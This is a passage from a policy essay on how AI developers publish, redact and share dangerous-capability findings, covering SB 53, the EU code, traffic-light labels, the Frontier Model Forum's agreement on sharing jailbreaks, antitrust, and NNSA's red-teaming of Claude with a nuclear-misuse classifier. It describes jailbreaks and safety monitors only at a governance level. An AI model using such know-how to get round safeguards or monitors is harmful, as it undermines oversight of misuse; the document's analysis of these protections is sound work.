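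Evaluators can also design a test so that less of it needs protecting. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory test in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign stand-in organisms. Another OpenAI test uses 21 experimental results that academics have not yet published, and these need protection only while the test is in use.

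### What silence gives away

Result-dependent secrecy has an obvious weakness. If developers publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones, a reader can guess what a missing result was.

How good the guess is depends on how often developers withhold results for other reasons. Let *q* be the probability, before any report, that a test had an alarming result. Let *a* be the chance that the developer withholds an alarming result and *b* the chance that it withholds a reassuring one. A reader who knows that the test took place and sees no report should put the probability of an alarming result at

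*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

Suppose that one test in ten gives an alarming result and the developer always withholds those results. If it also withholds 5% of reassuring results, the chance that a withheld result is alarming is 69%. If it withholds half of the reassuring results, the chance is only 18%.

Developers leave out biological results for many reasons, so their silence is currently fairly weak evidence about their testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers in July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. An outsider could not tell whether the others had run no trial or had kept one private. Interviews by Paskov and colleagues showed that researchers also hold back work for commercial reasons.

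Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview says that when a model has crossed a capability threshold and the necessary safeguards are in place, the company may describe its analysis of the threshold in less detail, because its view of the risk then depends less on that analysis. A short section in a system card may therefore mean that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards are good, or both.

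The FMF's guide reports that some experts want greater transparency when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim and the result is less hazardous. If the model has crossed a threshold, the guide accepts that researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. Each recommendation is reasonable for a single finding, but together they widen the gap between what developers publish after a good result and after a bad one. Readers could then more easily infer a bad result from a missing section.

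The harm from this inference depends on the model. Someone who guesses that a company's hosted model gave real help with a weapon would still not know at which stage it helped, and would have to get past the safeguards. The guess is more useful when anyone can download the model.

A developer can avoid most of the problem by deciding before a test which fields it will publish and which details it will share only with a narrower audience, whatever the result. The published fields could include the model version, the number of participants, the design and a risk level on a fixed scale. Active Site registered its main outcome before participants began work, so readers would notice if it later switched to a more flattering one. Registration alone does not oblige anyone to publish. Keeping every result secret would also prevent readers from inferring a result from silence, but outsiders could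 then check nothing.

### California's redaction rules

When a law requires developers to publish information, they have fewer innocent explanations for withholding it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the legislative findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers argued that access to information about the capabilities of advanced AI would benefit public trust.

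Under the Act, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The law firm ZwillGen explains that large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can meet these requirements. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so a finding of serious uplift is clearly relevant.

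A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect any of the following, or to comply with federal or state law:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

A company that redacts information must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. For instance, a developer that removed a scoring rubric on public safety grounds would have to tell readers that it had removed test material because of misuse risk, but would not have to describe the material.

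This rule works well for text that a company writes and then redacts, but less well for text that never enters the report. The Act requires only a summary of a risk assessment, so a developer can summarise an uplift study in two paragraphs, leave out the elicitation method and the transcripts, and redact nothing. It then has no redaction to explain, and the five-year rule for redacted information does not apply to what it left out. Most of the omissions in the three studies are of this kind.

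Andrea Martinez points out in the *American University Business Law Review* that the permission to redact covers only published documents. Developers often license data or tests from other companies under nondisclosure agreements, so they may have to reconcile those contracts with what the law requires them to disclose.

California receives some information that the public does not. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Before passing incident reports to other parts of government, officials must consider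 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

The Act exempts these reports from California's public records law, so one state office avoids the freedom-of-information problem that the bird flu papers raised. Health agencies and laboratories would still have to rely on officials to pass on what they need.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with stricter rules on records. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for someone else to repeat them. It also allowed developers to redact their public safety plans but gave the state's attorney general and homeland security officials access to a fuller version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it much closer to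 California's law, including on publication and redaction. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California. Paskov and colleagues note that both states require developers to report publicly on safety evaluations.

The European Union (EU) distinguishes more clearly between what regulators see and what the public sees. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must give a full report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary should describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, and may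 leave out material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California and the EU differ mainly in who holds the full text. In California the developer keeps the redacted material, and the state would normally see it only if it had a reason to ask. In the EU the AI Office already has the full report and can compare it with the public summary. If a summary described an uplift trial as reassuring but the full report showed that the trial had six people per group, the AI Office could notice, provided the report included the relevant details and its staff had the expertise to read them. Holding many companies' most sensitive findings in one place also makes the AI Office an attractive target for attackers.

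### How the rules have worked so far

There has been little enforcement so far. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, and only the attorney general can seek them. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The complaint was about safeguards, so it did not test the redaction clause. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of incident reports in 2027.

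Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of all its models together, are a better guide to how redaction works in practice. The contents page of the February 2026 report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can tell where material was removed but not what it covered.

Outside reviewers can partly make up for this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines a different part of that report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For an earlier review, METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

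The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on publication and redactions and another on external review. According to a Benzinga story on Webull, the policy requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports. It also lets Anthropic divide the unredacted material among several reviewers. This limits how much any one reviewer could leak, but a reviewer who sees only part of the material may miss a problem that is visible only in the whole.

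Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the limits of disclosing that a redaction exists. Anthropic removed one incident entirely. It had given an instance of its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal documents and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The review, which Anthropic published, criticised the removal. It described the incident as among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

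The company's own model had read the missing text, though it is hardly an independent reviewer. Readers who know only that an incident was left out cannot judge whether a general description of it would have been safe to publish.

The same report revealed a different gap in the February report, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, not "very low" as it originally wrote. The redaction rules would not have exposed that error, because Anthropic had not yet found the problem.

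## Colour labels and sharing between rival AI companies

A prompting method that gets dangerous biological advice out of one company's model may well work on its competitors' models too. The competitors can't repair the weakness from a redacted public report, so someone has to send them the details privately and tell them how widely they may share them. Cybersecurity teams have long had the same problem with software flaws and the traces that attackers leave. Many of them use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that a sender puts on information. Six large AI developers have a separate agreement, which they signed through the FMF in March 2025.

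### The labels

According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, a British government body called the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre established TLP in 1999. In 2015 an international association of teams that deal with cyberattacks, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), began to standardise it. *TLP 2.0 is here* (Kopriva, 2022) explains that organisations classify information by different and sometimes incompatible rules, so without a common label a sender would have to attach its whole rulebook to each message.

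FIRST published the current version, TLP 2.0, in August 2022 after a three-year consultation. It renamed the WHITE label CLEAR, added AMBER+STRICT, and removed colloquial wording that was hard to translate. FIRST counts four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER.

| Label | Who may receive the information | When a sender might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people in a meeting | Acting on it more widely would put someone's privacy, reputation or operations at significant risk |
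| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, but clients should not see it |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Recipients need help to act on it, but wider sharing is risky |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, though not through public channels | It would make a wider group more aware of a problem |
| CLEAR | Anyone | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

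The 2022 revision also defined three words that the labels depend on. In FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, an organisation is a group with formal membership and common policies. Clients are people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. A community is a group with shared goals, practices and informal trust, and can be as large as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country. If the sender doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means people who work in cyber defence.

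These definitions fit AI findings poorly. A hospital that pays for a chatbot is not the developer's client in this sense unless the developer also protects the hospital's network. If a tester marked a finding about toxins GREEN and added nothing else, network defenders across a country could read it, but virologists and health officials could not. The tester can avoid this by naming the intended community in an added note, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA calls a caveat.

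### Attaching a label and asking to share further

CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains how to label information. The sender first decides who should have the information and then picks the matching label. In a document, the label goes in the header and footer of every page. In an email, it goes at the start of the subject line and directly before the information. Senders can also mark where each label begins and ends, so a single report on a model could have a CLEAR headline and an AMBER+STRICT section on elicitation.

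Speakers state the label aloud. CISA tells listeners to treat anything without a label as CLEAR unless the organisers have set a different default. Under the CLEAR default, if a tester describes a sensitive result at a conference and forgets to state the label, the audience is free to repeat it.

Suppose company A sends company B an AMBER report about a way to bypass safeguards. B's staff may pass it to a client whose network they protect and who needs it, but CISA tells them to relabel the copy AMBER+STRICT. If the client's copy stayed AMBER, the client's security contractors could send it to their other clients, who could do the same, and AMBER would work like GREEN.

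Only the source can permit wider sharing. CISA describes three ways to get permission:

- Ask the source each time to approve particular recipients.
- Sign a standing agreement that names the further recipients.
- Ask the source to add a caveat that allows the sharing.

CISA lets an organisation use AMBER+STRICT information to protect outsiders without asking permission, provided that it doesn't show them the information. Under this rule, an AI company could block a misuse technique for all its customers without telling them what it had learned.

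The rules are less clear for industry groups. When a source sends a report to an information-sharing group, CISA allows the group's managers to distribute it to members if it is labelled AMBER, but requires the source's permission if it is labelled AMBER+STRICT. However, FIRST's definition allows an "organisation" to include the whole membership of such a group, so the managers could send an AMBER+STRICT report to every member without the source's permission. Rival companies that rely on these labels would benefit from agreeing in advance on which reading applies.

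### What a colour cannot do

TLP depends on trust. FIRST says it is not a formal classification scheme, and CISA notes that it is not legally binding and does not override legal obligations. Ignoring a label does not in itself break the law, but anyone who does so may lose the trust of the people who send reports.

The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits the US government to following the labels on cybersecurity information that companies and individuals share voluntarily, unless this conflicts with law or policy. US-CERT, a federal cybersecurity team whose work CISA has since taken over, explained that TLP does not apply to classified information and is not a category of CUI. FIRST adds that the labels are not intended to affect freedom-of-information law, so an agency could not refuse a request for a finding just because it is labelled RED.

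Even RED means different things depending on who issues it. Under FIRST's standard, a recipient may not share the information with anyone else. ANSSI (2022), the French cybersecurity agency, lets recipients of its own RED information share it with a clearly identified team in the same legal entity, on a need-to-know basis. ANSSI's version is easier to act on, since one engineer can rarely repair a safeguard alone. ANSSI applies FIRST's definitions to labels from other senders, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

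TLP also has no standard way to limit how recipients use information or to set an end date for a label. APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018) says that TLP only covers who may receive the information. AMBER allows recipients to pass information on only to protect themselves and their clients and to prevent further harm, but it doesn't restrict what they do with the information themselves.

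### Two attempts to control use

The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) dates from 2016, when it became part of the standard vocabulary of MISP, a platform for sharing information about malware. It addresses a particular danger, which is that a defender's response may tell an attacker that someone has noticed the attack. PAP uses the same colours as TLP, and ANSSI interprets them as follows:

- **RED:** recipients may use the information only on isolated systems set aside for investigation, for example to search old logs.
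- **AMBER:** they may also take passive steps that the attacker cannot see, such as looking for malicious code on working systems.
- **GREEN:** they may take visible steps that do not intrude on the attacker's systems, such as blocking traffic from an address.
- **CLEAR:** they may do anything that the law and any licence allow.

ANSSI puts both a TLP and a PAP label on its operational information, and uses eight of the 16 possible pairs. It might choose TLP:AMBER with PAP:RED to warn several organisations about an attacker who must not be alerted, and TLP:AMBER with PAP:GREEN when it wants them to block the attacker. It never pairs TLP:CLEAR with a restricted PAP level, presumably because the attacker could read the warning too.

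AI developers could use PAP labels to avoid alerting attackers. If a company learned from a rival that a group was using models to plan an attack, and suspended the group's accounts the next day, the group would know that someone had noticed. With a PAP label, the rival could ask for silent monitoring first. PAP would do little to protect the rival's commercial interests, though, because it sorts actions by what an attacker can see, and the company receiving a finding could use it to improve its own product without revealing anything to an attacker.

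FIRST's Information Exchange Policy (IEP) covers more than TLP. *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) describes machine-readable fields that a sender attaches to information. One field is for TLP. Others specify whether recipients must encrypt the information when they send it on, which actions they may take, whether they may warn affected people, whether they must name or conceal the source, and whether they may resell the information. Two more fields give a start date and an end date.

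A sender can impose an embargo by attaching two policies, such as one that marks a finding RED until 1 March and another that marks it GREEN from then on. If the periods overlap, recipients must apply a strict default that marks the finding RED and allows only actions inside their own networks. The embargo must end on a fixed date, which is awkward for developers who want to keep a weakness private until they have repaired it. Nobody can edit an existing policy, so if the repair is late the developer has to issue a new one.

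MacDonald and colleagues state that an IEP is not a legal agreement, although a sender can use it to link to one. The ban on resale covers only unmodified copies and equivalent versions in another format, so recipients may sell information they derive from what they receive. This is a serious gap for rival AI companies, since one could use a shared elicitation technique to build a better product without reselling the original report. A company worried about this needs a contract.

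### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreed directly on what they may do with each other's information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all the member companies had signed a voluntary agreement. Over the previous year, the FMF had worked out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also run a few preliminary briefings, for example to alert researchers at other companies to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

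The agreement covers information in three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or tampering with a model's training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who may be behind the attempts and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or models acting autonomously.

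An uplift result falls into the last category. The elicitation method behind it may also count as a vulnerability if it defeats safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses for the information companies receive, all limited to safety and security. Companies may use it to detect threats, plan for incidents, design evaluations, strengthen safeguards, monitor for misuse, find weaknesses in their own systems, do safety research, write internal safety policies and train models more safely.

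This limit is much tighter than any TLP label sets, but it is hard to enforce because safety work and product work overlap. A team that borrows a rival's elicitation method to test its own model for dangerous abilities also learns how to get better ordinary performance out of the model. Outsiders would have no way to notice if that knowledge reached the product team. The brief describes no audits or penalties and sets no time limit on the restrictions.

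The FMF has not said publicly whether members use TLP or any other marking. Its announcement, the brief, a progress update and the *FMF Information Sharing* page do not mention a marking scheme. The FMF also does not present its reporting tiers for biological tests as labels for what members exchange.

### The record so far

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had successfully shared information covered by the agreement. The update does not specify how many reports the companies exchanged, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or what anyone fixed as a result. The May brief calls the first year's results promising and credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples.

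The February update lists some of the material, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None of these is a finding about what a company's own model can do. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

Companies may well share jailbreaks more readily than capability findings. A jailbreak often works on several models, so each company can benefit from an exchange. A company that reports a dangerous ability in an unreleased model tells its rivals about a future product and may expose itself to legal trouble. The public record doesn't show whether any member has ever made such a report.

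Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor violates their terms of service by training its own model on their models' outputs. There is a safety argument for this cooperation, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the companies' revenue.

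### Sharing and reporting

The May brief separates information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and information moves in several directions. Reporting follows a particular event, goes one way to an authority, and is usually required by law. The FMF distinguishes both from incident response, the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

The FMF mainly worries that a company might trigger a duty to report to a regulator just by sharing information with other companies. Companies would then share less, especially about near misses and early warnings. The worry is reasonable, though the FMF's members are also the companies that would have to file the reports. Most capability findings come from tests rather than incidents, so under the FMF's scheme companies would usually share them through the voluntary channel. Officials would learn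 of them only if the company chose to tell them or a separate law, such as California's, required it.

Companies also fear that what they share could lead to penalties or lawsuits. According to the FMF, the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants have such fears, and unclear law makes this worse. A message warning rivals that a model can help with weapons is also evidence that the sender knew of the danger. Existing cybersecurity protections are of limited use here. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which CISA's guide mentions, to protect companies that share technical signs of cyberattacks, and an uplift trial in biology produces no such signs.

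### Antitrust

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", which compares its harms and benefits to competition.

Sending a rival a test result is not an agreement to restrain trade, but the result may reveal that an unreleased model exists, how capable it is and roughly when it might go on sale. If several companies then delayed their releases, a court might wonder whether they had agreed to. The model version and the date are therefore the sensitive details for antitrust purposes, though they would be of little use to someone planning an attack. An intermediary could remove them before passing on the rest. The FMF says that its legal and technical systems ensure antitrust compliance, but it has not published how they work.

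The antitrust risk became more concrete in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The suit alleges harm to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs built their case from public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one. The case is about slowing development rather than sharing findings, but company lawyers are likely to be more cautious about both.

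The companies have asked for legal protection, but the Trump administration has shown little sympathy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building a barrier against competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at once. Some critics outside government agree, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Senators had been more receptive. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence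 policy bill earlier in the year, before negotiations over it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' views on whether rivals who agree to slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert warned against weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision that rejected public safety as a justification for professional engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

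The experts' answers suggest that narrow sharing, such as an exchange of test results, can probably proceed under current law. An agreement to slow releases is much harder to defend. Miller, a lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A business review letter on the FMF agreement could settle much of the doubt, and the companies would have to explain to the government what they exchange.

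### Who is left out

The FMF's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not a member, so it has no right under the agreement to hear about a weakness the members have found, even if its own models have the same weakness.

Academics and independent testers are also outside the agreement, although the FMF's reporting tiers would let trusted ones see detailed methods. A university researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it to a developer, but cannot see what the companies already know under the agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot check the FMF's claim that the sharing works.

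In February, the FMF said it would test sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers. It also plans further channels for governments and others, and wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. It has not named the new companies or given a date, and it has not announced any plan to give academics the findings themselves.

Each new participant is another possible source of leaks. The benefit of sharing also varies. A developer that releases its model's weights cannot fix the copies already in use, so a warning helps most before the release.

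Three of the members are also planning a separate standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies wanted to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's Chinese account of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Its membership was undecided, and the planners did not expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry feared that the body would make it harder for competitors to help set standards.

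## Nuclear weapons questions and information that is secret by law

AI companies can put a colour label on a biology finding or agree by contract on how rivals may use it. They have much less choice about nuclear weapons information, because US law can treat it as secret no matter who writes it down. Someone with no clearance or access to government files could produce such information from public sources, and a chatbot may be able to as well.

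### The "born secret" rule

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), applies whoever the author is. By contrast, ordinary national security information is open until an official classifies it.

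Lawyers call the nuclear rule "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that people who communicate or receive Restricted Data can face fines and prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

The Energy Department, which is responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, applies the definition more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover a lecture on power stations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department may classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". Officials consider whether experts already know the information, whether it would help another country or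 terrorists, and whether the public would benefit from it. If they have significant doubt, they may not classify it, as under the 2009 order. They generally presume that detailed weapon designs are secret and that basic science and civilian power reactors are unclassified, so a student who asks a chatbot how a reactor works is not close to seeking secret information.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information generated privately without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. The Department of Energy must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. But the department presumes that new information within the definition is secret until it decides otherwise, and the rule does not specify whether this presumption applies to privately generated information before the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides.

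Restricted Data has no expiry date, and a leak doesn't automatically end its secrecy. The Department of Energy reviews its classification guides at least every five years. Its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed in May that the rule should expire after five years unless the Secretary extends it. The information would still be secret under the Act, but private authors would lose the procedure the rule provides.

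### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, asked the Energy Department to check the technical accuracy of a draft article. In the draft, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, used interviews and public sources to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The department's reviewers decided that a significant part of it was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

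In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted that some of the information was already public. The government argued that the danger came from explaining several concepts together for the first time. The physicist Hans Bethe supported this in a sworn statement, and Warren agreed that the article contained vital concepts missing from public sources. He credited Morland with asking the right questions and recognising which facts mattered.

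Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and get a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, which a later court could correct, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war.

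Before ruling, Warren offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer, all with security clearances. The parties didn't agree, and he banned publication of the technical passages until a full trial. As far as he knew, no US court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

The ban lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the government dropped its case after others published the information. The magazine then ran Morland's article. No appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional, so the case is a weak precedent.

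The lawsuit also revealed how much a writer without a clearance could work out from open sources. A foreign weapons designer could not read the article, but could read a public ruling that called it more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in print. The department's current rule forbids people with access to Restricted Data from commenting on whether apparent secrets in open literature are accurate or classified, because an answer would confirm them. The government can hardly follow that policy while asking a court to ban an article.

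### How NNSA tested Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts were "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get it to give help that someone could misuse for weapons. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one.

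Running the model in a secret environment let NNSA test it without sharing secrets with Anthropic. NNSA's experts could ask questions that were themselves sensitive and compare the answers with what they knew. Anthropic's engineers could not have done this themselves because they had neither the questions nor the correct answers.

After a year of these tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, written at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it. According to Anthropic, the indicators help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. An indicator can identify a type of question as worrying without revealing the secret fact that makes it so. The list still shows which topics worry the government, and Anthropic has described it without publishing it.

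### The classifier

Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these from NNSA's examples, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated the process.

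In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures also reveal roughly how many harmless prompts the test contained. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, the share *s* of weapons prompts satisfies

*s* × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962,

so *s* is about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. When a test finds no false alarms in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper 95% limit), which here is almost 4%.

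That uncertainty matters because real attempts to get help with weapons are rare. Suppose 10,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them are worrying. The classifier would probably catch nine or ten. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, that would add about 100 false flags, and more than nine in ten flags would be false.

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team. This is better evidence than the invented prompts because the red team did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic says the classifier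 performed well in real use but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for that use.

The classifier and the test both drew on NNSA's guidance, so if NNSA left out an important topic, the classifier could miss it without the test showing a problem. NNSA would probably be the only party able to notice, and Anthropic's account leaves out what its red team found.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that any of this achieves much. Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The *Progressive* case is a partial answer, because Morland also started without secrets and a court still found that the article contained some. Testing could show whether a model can select and connect public facts as well as Morland did, but the public has no NNSA results to judge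 by. The classifier can also be useful with a weak model, because it may reveal users looking for this kind of help.

### Other developers

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. No other developer appears to have announced such a safeguard in 2026.

The original partnership ran into political trouble on 27 February, when the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* quoted the Energy Department as saying that it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. Anthropic doesn't need NNSA's permission to keep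 running a classifier it has already built, but without NNSA it would have no obvious way to learn that the indicators were out of date or that a newer model had crossed a line.

In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. NNSA presented it as part of its digital modernisation, not as a place to test AI companies' models, but it might make those tests easier if NNSA allowed them.

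### A transcript that nobody at the company may read

Suppose a tester at a company where no one has a security clearance asks the company's model a series of questions about nuclear weapons. The model combines public facts into what looks like a working design concept, but the tester cannot tell whether it is right.

The transcript's legal status depends partly on who commissioned the test. If the company was working under a government contract, the special procedure for private work does not apply, and the department's classification director would decide. If it was testing on its own account, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could classify the transcript. In either case, the transcript could be classified even if every source was public. As under the 2009 order, harmless facts can become secret in combination, so answering many questions about the same subject could produce Restricted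 Data even if no single answer did.

The company's safest course is to stop the test and let nobody else read the transcript. This is hard because companies often send flagged conversations to reviewers or to another AI model. If the Secretary classified the transcript, the tester would already know its contents.

The rule requires anyone who generates possible Restricted Data to protect it at the highest level that might apply until someone authorised has reviewed it. An ordinary company server does not meet that standard, and the transcript may also be in logs and backups. The department wrote the rule in 2018, before chatbots were widely used, and included no procedure for such copies. Deleting every copy would solve the storage problem but destroy the evidence of what the model can do.

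The company can contact the Energy Department and describe the event without sending the transcript by ordinary email. If it wants to publish the transcript, it must get the department's review first. Sending the transcript to other Frontier Model Forum members would be much riskier, even though their agreement covers nuclear capabilities. The company could warn them in general terms that a line of questioning had caused concern, much as NNSA did with its indicators, but a specific warning could reveal too much.

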